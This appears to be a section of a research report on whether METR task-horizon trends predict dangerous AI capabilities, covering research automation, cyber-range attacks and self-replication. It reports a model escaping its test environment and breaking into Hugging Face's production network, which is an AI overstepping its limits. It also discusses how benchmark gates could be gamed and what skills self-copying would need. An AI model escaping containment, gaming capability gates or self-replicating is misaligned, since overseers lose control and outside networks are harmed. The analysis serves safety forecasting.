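In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment as well as ones that a program can score. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks, but they did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design any evaluation that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

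Models are improving at evaluation design, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR's staff. A forecaster also can't calculate a doubling time from these two ratings. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

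AI may improve more slowly at these tasks because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. Choosing a research direction is one such task.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release shows a similar difference. In observations from September, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it performed strongly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

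Results on the Remote Labor Index, where people score the work, are more encouraging. The index tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

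If success on these projects falls with length as it does in METR's suite, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% corresponds to about five and a half doublings of the horizon in a year. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would have doubled about three and a half times, and the success rate would have reached 17%. Progress on these human-scored projects has therefore been at least as fast as on METR's tasks.

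The conversion is rough because small differences matter a lot when success rates are as low as 2.5%. The projects also lack some kinds of messiness. The agent starts from a written brief and produces a finished piece of work, and no client changes the requirements halfway through.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

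OpenAI's November follow-up covered tasks that researchers gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On METR's average success curve, a 46% success rate on tasks of this length implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about one-twelfth of METR's 27-hour figure for the best public models.

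Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If the two kinds of task were equally long, this gap in success rates would match the effect of a 16-fold difference in length. Automatic scoring cannot explain the whole gap, since the agents did worst at writing software, which makes up most of METR's suite.

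Familiarity with the code, rather than messiness, may explain part of the 12-fold gap. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on code that was new to the contractors. If OpenAI's two to four hours refer to its own researchers, their knowledge of the company's systems could account for the whole gap.

The 46% success rate also covers only tasks researchers chose to give to agents. They probably held back some they expected agents to fail, so the rate for all two-to-four-hour research tasks may be lower.

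### Naam's comparison at 80% success

The gap is larger at a higher success rate. Naam divided each model's extrapolated 80% horizon by the 80% horizon in its developer's internal data, and got ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For Google, he used the model card released with Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam also compared the in-house horizons with that of the strongest model available on September 1, which he estimated at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives in-house 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

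He concludes that real research is much messier than METR's tasks and that forecasts based on the METR trend are badly misleading. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, so he and OpenAI disagree mainly about what the gap implies, not whether it exists.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may estimate METR horizons poorly. This matters most for the ratios of 133 and 177. METR's own measurement in November was 27 hours at 50% success, which corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%. By that standard, the 26.7-hour estimate is about five times too long, although the change of task suite may explain some of the difference. Using 5.4 hours instead gives ratios of about 27 for OpenAI and 36 for Google, close to Naam's figures for matching models.

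Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. This could explain the high ratios for the strongest model, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with estimates for the same models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a person could complete every task in METR's original suite. People don't usually check this before giving an agent ordinary work, so some in-house tasks may lack necessary information or depend on an approach that cannot succeed. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete about 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

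The next table shows how much shorter the measured horizon would be on METR's average success curve.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times shorter | 1.4 times shorter |
| 10% | 1.3 times shorter | 2.2 times shorter |
| 15% | 1.5 times shorter | 4.9 times shorter |
| 18% | 1.7 times shorter | 14 times shorter |
| 20% | 1.8 times shorter | No 80% horizon |

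If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the ratio of 33 would fall to about seven. The true share is unknown, but a small number of impossible tasks could account for much of the gap at 80% success, though they would explain far less of it at 50%.

These failures are a poor measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. A company that wants to replace its researchers would still care about the failures, because a person might notice that a task was impossible and suggest another.

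### A constant discount or a widening gap

Naam's most important claim for forecasting is that the gap is growing. Suppose METR's horizon doubles every D months and the ratio between it and the real-world horizon doubles every G months. The doubling time for real work, R, is then given by

1/R = 1/D − 1/G

If the ratio is constant, the last term is zero and real-world horizons grow as fast as METR's. If D is 3.6 months and the ratio doubles once a year, real-world horizons double every 5.1 months. If the ratio also doubled every 3.6 months, real-world horizons would not grow at all.

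Naam's evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon between June and October. That is a short period, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of tasks that are impossible. If that share had risen from 10% to 15% over those four months because researchers had started giving agents more ambitious work, this alone would have shrunk the measured horizon by a factor of about 2.2, cancelling all the growth expected from a 3.6-month doubling time.

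OpenAI's results for two-to-four-hour tasks are less sensitive to this problem and cover a longer period. METR's average success curve predicts a success rate of 49% in October if the agents' horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from March, and 35% if they had doubled every seven months. The actual rate was 46%, which implies a doubling time of about four months.

If anything, this estimate may understate progress, since OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. But it depends on only two data points and on a success curve from METR's suite. The large gap between OpenAI's 50% and 80% horizons suggests a flatter curve, and with a flatter curve the same rise in success would imply even faster growth.

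The evidence so far favors a roughly constant discount for work that someone can describe and hand over. OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trend, success on the Remote Labor Index rose faster, and performance on the messier half of METR's original suite improved about as fast as on the cleaner half. The case for a widening gap is stronger for work such as choosing research directions or designing evaluations, where developers can't easily train models by trial and error and METR has no trend to extrapolate.

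From an in-house horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026, agents would reach a one-month horizon on OpenAI's research work in August 2028 if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or in November 2028 if they doubled every four months. Starting from METR's own horizon instead gives September 2027. Starting from the 12-minute horizon at 80% success, with doubling every 3.6 months, gives September 2029.

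A developer does not need to add these delays if it chose its threshold by comparing METR's horizons with events inside AI companies. For example, the rough calibration based on Anthropic's research speedup already accounts for the difference between benchmark tasks and real research, because AI had sped up the company's work despite that difference. The forecast would still need correcting if the difference grew, so developers that rely on METR's trend should keep measuring success on their own research tasks at a fixed length and difficulty.

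## How the choice of domain and tasks changes the trend

A developer that tests agents on its own research work has to decide which tasks to include, and a different choice would give a different horizon. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit by defining the horizon relative to a population of tasks, D:

p(t) = the agent's average success rate on tasks from D that take people time t

If D changes, the task length at which p(t) crosses 50% can change even though the agent is the same. METR's D is mostly software work, so METR's trend may not hold for other kinds of work, or even for other software tasks.

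### Horizons outside METR's suite

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use, driving and video. Many of these lacked human times or results for individual tasks. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed a success curve with a typical slope and calculated the horizon that would produce that score given the task lengths. Where human times were missing, it used rough estimates of those lengths.

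OSWorld, a set of simple tasks in ordinary desktop programs, shows how to infer a horizon from a benchmark score. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, people completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. If every task took 112 seconds, METR's average slope would imply a horizon of about 70 seconds for a system that scored 40%. But the same calculation gives people a horizon of only six minutes, and they can use a computer for longer than that. Unclear tasks and careless participants lower scores regardless of task length. Horizons inferred this way are therefore better for comparing systems on one benchmark than for measuring how long a task each system could complete.

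METR called its results for individual benchmarks fairly noisy. They fell into four groups.

| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
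| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Not comparable with the others | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Video understanding | Video-MME, CGBench | Over 50% success on one-hour videos | Measure may not apply |

METR's suite was typical of the first group, which is some evidence that its tasks are not unusual. But the range of doubling times is wide. At two to six months per doubling, going from 27 hours to a working month would take between five and 16 months. SWE-bench Verified is near the fast end, with a doubling time of 70 days, though its growth is probably slower than that because the figure relies on annotators' guesses about task length.

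Task horizons grew much more slowly in self-driving, at 0.6 doublings a year. An eightfold increase takes five years at that rate, compared with 11 months at METR's recent rate for software. On video questions, the time a person needs barely predicted whether a model would succeed. A person has to watch an hour-long video for an hour even if the question is about one scene, so the video's length is a poor guide to how hard the question is.

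METR's 2025 estimate of the gap between time horizons for software and visual computer use was still the standard figure in November 2026, when *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cited it. Because the paper took the ratio from METR's study, it is not evidence that the gap has lasted. If the ratio had stayed the same since 2025, METR's 27-hour software horizon would correspond to between 16 and 41 minutes of visual computer use. Visual computer use would then be 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or 19 to 24 months at the recent rate, and agents would reach a one-month horizon on it between April and September 2029 instead of September 2027.

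A short horizon in one domain can lower an agent's success rate on a project that mostly requires work in another. Suppose a project needs ten hours of programming and one hour of using a graphical program, and the agent's horizon is 27 hours for the programming and 25 minutes for the graphical work. On METR's average success curve, it completes the programming 70% of the time and the graphical work 32% of the time. If the two are independent, it finishes the project 22% of the time. It would finish 11 hours of pure programming 69% of the time.

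Agents can sometimes avoid using a screen, where they are weak, by writing code instead. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes agents that make 3D content by writing programs for modeling software and game engines. An agent that replaces an hour of clicking with a script is working in the domain where its horizon is longest, so a forecaster has to consider which tasks agents can turn into code, as well as how fast they improve at using a screen.

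### Answers without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling time ranged from 246 days for mathematics and science to 387 days for language and reasoning. The mathematics and science figure is not far from the roughly 210 days that Kwa and colleagues found for software between 2019 and 2025. Even so, 246 days is more than twice METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days).

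At these rates, the ratio between the two horizons would double every 22 months, so a forecast that used a fixed factor to correct for the difference between the domains would be off by a factor of two after that time. But the estimates are noisy, according to the paper. The slower pace without written reasoning is more believable than the exact order of the domains.

That slower pace fits the evidence that reasoning models caused much of the recent acceleration. It also limits what a developer can infer from METR's trend about a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, which matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior.

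### Labor-market tasks rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of ordinary office work. It started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, kept those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and turned 6,648 of them into about 12,000 concrete examples. Five of 41 models answered each example. People with experience of the job estimated how long the task would take a person and rated the answers from one to nine, according to how a manager would see them. Sixty percent of answers were rated seven or more, which meant that the manager could use them without edits.

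Tasks that were ten times longer were only slightly harder. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which takes 60% to 34%. METR's curves for individual agents are steeper still, with a drop of about 2 for the same increase in length.

Mertens and colleagues describe two patterns that progress could follow. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, progress is a "crashing wave", in which agents go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. If success rates fall only gradually, progress is a "rising tide", in which agents improve on short and long tasks together.

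Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Fitting each model separately did not produce curves as steep as METR's. They suspect that the kind of work matters more, because METR's tasks have more definite right answers.

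The slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together, so the subject of the work cannot be the whole explanation. The task format may matter more. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or talking to anyone. A person might spend two days on a memo of that length, mostly gathering information. A model given that information in its prompt has a much shorter job, while METR's agents have to work through the steps themselves.

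The flat curve also makes the doubling time misleading. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's. It follows from

doubling time = (drop in log-odds when a task is twice as long) / (monthly rise in log-odds from better models)

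A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is 0.08 per doubling, so a rise of 0.03 a month doubles the horizon in about three months. With the steeper slope from METR's data, the same improvement would have given a doubling time of almost 11 months.

With a doubling time of 2.7 months, the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time grew from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours over those 15 months. But success on both 1.5-hour and 70-hour tasks rose by only about ten percentage points. Nguyen and Fithian warn against treating a jump in the horizon as a large gain in capability when success rates at both ends have changed little, as is clearly the case here.

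Warning dates taken from this curve would be almost arbitrary, because raising the required success rate from 60% to 80% would delay them by about 33 months, compared with about six months on METR's average curve at its recent growth rate. The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates at a fixed task length. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continued, models would produce usable answers to most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Their data end in 2025, before much of the acceleration that METR has since reported.

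### Changing the software tasks

Even among software tasks, the choice of tasks can change the trend. When METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the change came from older models. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. GPT-4's lower estimate on the new suite accounts for four-fifths of that difference, and Opus 4.5's higher estimate accounts for the rest. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time is 172 days on the old suite and 151 on the new one.

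The move to new testing software doesn't explain GPT-4's drop, because METR ran that version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model. But the two trends don't cover exactly the same models, since METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had tested on TH1. This may account for some of the change from 165 days to 131.

Over the full period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This stability is less reassuring than it looks because METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These are the earliest models on the chart, and they strongly influence the slope.

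TH1 had already shown horizons growing tenfold a year since the start of 2024, doubling every 109 days, but the update was easy to misread as showing a new acceleration in AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, concluded that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and called the faster progress the most relevant part of the release. The post also expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's rate in November 2026 was still tenfold a year.

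### How few tasks decide the estimate

*How to game the METR plot* argues that people drew large conclusions from very few tasks. In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks of that length. Six of those took two to four hours, and most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of those between two and four hours, and METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The post's author suspects that Anthropic, for safety reasons, avoided training the model in hacking. If so, the model's weakness at hacking shortened its horizon for software work in general.

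A reader commenting on the post suggests a way to estimate how much one task affects an agent's measured horizon. If task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks an agent passes is almost enough to determine its horizon. With six tasks between two and four hours long, each additional pass lengthens the horizon by about a sixth of a doubling, or 12%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, one extra pass would look like five weeks of progress, and passing all six would look like seven months.

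A developer could exploit this, since HCAST publishes a description of every task and anyone can buy or generate similar problems for training. The post does not accuse companies of doing so, but notes that they already train models on machine learning and cybersecurity for other reasons, so METR's chart covers the skills they are working hardest to improve, and other skills may be growing more slowly.

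The opposite error is more dangerous for a gate. A model with little training in hacking could fail the capture-the-flag contests and so stay below the limit, even if it is fully able to automate AI research.

The post's claim that the exponential trend is almost built into the method is weaker. The post recovered the same trend from overall scores alone by assuming a fixed slope. But as another reader replied, a model that solves one more task stays on the trend only if it is released at the right time. A METR employee added that many other success curves produce the same exponential growth.

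The author also suspected that human time predicted success only on tasks shorter than a minute. A reader who removed METR's single-step tasks found nearly the same slope, although human time then explained 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%. Few tasks and noisy predictions are good reasons to distrust one model's horizon, but they do not account for six years of growth in horizons.

TH1.1 only partly solved the problem. Models soon reached the range of its added long tasks, and Alexander Barry found for METR that a few RE-Bench problems still had a large effect on Opus 4.6's horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also criticizes the suite for its very wide intervals and lack of long tasks. It originally criticized METR for not testing the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, but withdrew this because METR had tested both and found no difference.

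According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations METR introduced along with TH2 but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. TH2's longer tasks would not be enough on their own if many of them tested the same skill. METR could check for this by removing one kind of task at a time and publishing how much each model's horizon changes.

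### Tasks for a gate

Whoever sets a gate should specify its task population in advance and match it to the danger. METR described its original tasks as capturing skills needed for research or software engineering, which is specific enough for tracking general progress. But a gate for AI R&D automation needs tasks sampled from the work of AI researchers, in proportion to the time they spend on each kind of task, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. Hacking contests should go in a separate suite with its own limit.

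The developer should also report each kind of work separately, because a long average horizon can hide one step that agents can't do. It should then check that the time these tasks take humans predicts whether agents succeed at them. If the success rate falls as slowly with task length as Mertens and colleagues found, a limit in hours is useless, and the gate should instead use the success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

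Any suite will eventually need new tasks, so the gate also needs a rule for replacing old ones. Suppose a developer had set a three-hour limit on TH1. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 18 minutes on TH1 but three hours and 34 minutes on TH1.1, so the change of tasks alone would have put the same model over the limit.

To prevent this, the developer could test several models near the limit on both suites and move the limit by the average change in their horizons. From TH1 to TH1.1, horizons rose by 29% for o3, 18% for Claude Opus 4, 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The geometric mean is an increase of 27%, which would move the limit to about three hours and 49 minutes. GPT-5 would still be under it and Opus 4.5 over it. But the four changes differ by up to half a doubling, so the converted limit is uncertain by nearly two months of progress at the recent rate.

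This conversion works only with models that have not saturated either suite. For the move to TH2, that would mean older models such as Opus 4.5. The developer should also set the new limit before it tests its next model, so that nobody can choose the tasks or the conversion to get a particular result.

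## Whether the trend carries over to dangerous tasks

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, with some hacking puzzles. A forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict when agents will be capable of autonomous cyberattacks or self-replication assumes that agents improve at those things about as fast as at software. Offensive cybersecurity is the best place to test this assumption because several groups have measured horizons for it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has run agents against whole simulated networks.

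### Reasons to expect transfer

Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, which is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one index. Hacking seems to fit this pattern. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge from general gains in autonomy and programming, without developers training for them explicitly.

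Dangerous projects contain a lot of ordinary software work. Someone breaking into a network has to read unfamiliar code, write small programs and work out why they fail. A model copying itself to a rented server would have to install software and fix configuration errors. An agent that can't do this work can't finish the project, so a short software horizon is fairly good evidence that an agent can't complete a long dangerous project. A long software horizon is weaker evidence that it can, because it may still fail at the rest of the work.

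Some of the agreement between software and hacking trends is built in, since METR's suite includes hacking contests.

### Reasons to doubt it

In most of METR's tasks, an agent that makes a mistake can read the error message and try again, but an intruder on a monitored network may get only one try. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If defenders had a 2% chance of catching the agent at each step, it would complete all 32 unnoticed about half the time. With a 10% chance, that would fall to 3%, however well the agent programs. Defenders can use AI too, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of offence alone leave this out.

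Some of the knowledge an agent needs is hard to get because no public document contains it, such as how a particular company has laid out its network or who reads its logs. Book knowledge may also not be enough to finish a job. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models had outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

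Safeguards reduce what most users can get a model to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals do not stop someone who has stolen the weights, and users can cheaply remove refusals from models with downloadable weights. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading such models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards therefore affect when many people can use a capability more than when it first exists.

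All of this would make the danger arrive later than the software trend implies. But some harmful acts are short. Deleting a company's backups or approving a fraudulent payment takes a person about a minute, and an agent with the right access could do either with a horizon no longer than that. For such acts, an agent's permissions matter much more than its horizon.

Some dangerous tasks also have no measured human completion time because nobody has performed them. One example is keeping a self-copying model running for a month while investigators look for it. Any threshold in hours for that task would be an expert's guess.

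### Horizons for hacking tasks

In mid-2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that take humans an estimated half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. Peters described the work as a rough research note. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists single-shot evaluations among its limitations.

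*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) gives a figure ten times as high, finding that AI could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. It used results from a March 2025 hacking contest in which nearly 4,000 human teams solved at least one challenge. Two teams entered a total of four AI agents, and the best agent finished in the top 10% of all registered teams.

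Much of the difference probably comes from the human completion times. Peters used times from one benchmark, Cybench, to estimate many of the others. Peters agreed with a reader that the Cybench times were hard to compare with other human times, and thought this might explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. The gap between six minutes and an hour is 3.3 doublings, or 17 months at a five-month doubling time.

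AISI's first published trend relied on experts' estimates of task length. The 50% horizon grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reported a faster rate. By then AISI had timed experts on more than a third of its tasks, and it focused on horizons at 80% success. In February it had estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When any single model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

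Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals for a 2026 study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

| Study | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contest, March 2025 | 50% | about 1 hour | not estimated |
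| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2025 | 50% | over 1 hour | about 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | about 3 hours | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

These doubling times are similar to METR's or somewhat longer. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own. Horizons doubled every 5.7 months on Lyptus's tasks, compared with every 3 to 3.5 months on METR's since 2024. The lengths of the horizons agree less well. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, four times as long as on Lyptus's.

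But the hacking horizons depend heavily on how many tokens of text the agent may process. Lyptus allowed two million per task. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers gave it ten million to retry the tasks it had failed. That gain equals ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured. Some of it must come from the second attempt itself, since the researchers did not also re-run the tasks the model had completed.

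AISI capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens because the best models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. A fixed cap makes horizons look shorter. It also makes their growth look slower, because AISI found that newer models benefit most from larger budgets.

### From a small network to a hardened one

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when something fails. One range had nine stages. When AISI published its *Trends Report*, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages but rarely managed the other two.

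In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The network was weakly defended, the agent started with access to it, and AISI had deliberately left a route for the agent to find. A later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

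AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results that AISI published on December 1.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median running time | Median cost |
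|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The running times measure how long the agents took, not how long a person would need. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Several test conditions made the task easier for the agents. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that the range had automated controls but no security team to respond. A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker who had already broken into the network would. The lack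 of internet access made the task harder. The network was also smaller than most companies', which gave the agents fewer ways in but less to search. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The result is strong evidence that an agent can find its own way through a well-built network, but it is not evidence that an agent can break in from outside or stay hidden from people looking for it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that staying hidden is a real weakness. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had improved at other kinds of attack. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The foothold in AISI's test may explain part of the difference between AISI's result and Irregular's.

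Agents have also attacked real networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and has a reason to stress the danger, and one intrusion does not show how often such attempts would fail. The experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think that well-established security practices can largely control the threat. That may be true only for companies that follow those practices, and many don't.

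### Would the software trend have given these dates?

METR's software trend would have been a decent guide to the growth of hacking horizons until early 2026, but after that, models reached longer hacking horizons well before the trend would have predicted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. Eight hours is 4.9 doublings beyond that. Models would have reached eight hours in September 2027 at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, or in June 2027 at METR's rate of 4.2 months. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and the best model of September 2025 may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Even if that model's horizon was twice as long as Sonnet 4.5's, though, both forecasts would have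 been at least nine months late.

METR's data did not show the same jump. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. METR's task suite was close to saturated, so software ability may also have jumped without showing up in the results. Either way, someone watching METR's chart would not have seen the change in hacking ability.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and found a smaller lead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262%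 above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models. But he considers that renewed ability to be effectively a break. If he is right, a forecaster could have predicted the jump by tracking the size of models in training, but not by extrapolating from past task horizons.

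AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built Zero Energy had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved the range, and AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. The range went from no successes to success on every attempt in about two months' worth of releases. On METR's average success curve, going from 20% to 80% success takes 4.6 doublings, or almost 17 months at the recent rate. That curve is gradual because it averages over many tasks, while success on any one task can jump within a model or two.

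OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity provides another check. A model meets it if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said early tests could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. The best public models then had a software horizon of 27 hours. A developer that had treated a one-month horizon as the sign of this danger would have expected it in September 2027, ten months after OpenAI gave the rating.

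This is the second dangerous capability to appear at about that horizon, after the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. Both cases suggest that a one-month threshold is too high, though two cases from the same few months don't establish a rule.

### Self-replication

There is much less data on self-replication. In spring 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. They cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. The tasks are simplified, so a model that passes them might still fail in the real world.

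On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. On METR's average success curve, this rise corresponds to about 5.6 doublings of the time horizon in about 28 months, or one every five months. The horizons METR measured had doubled every 4.3 to 5.4 months since 2023, depending on the suite. The conversion is rough, but average performance on replication tasks seems to have improved about as fast as performance on software tasks.

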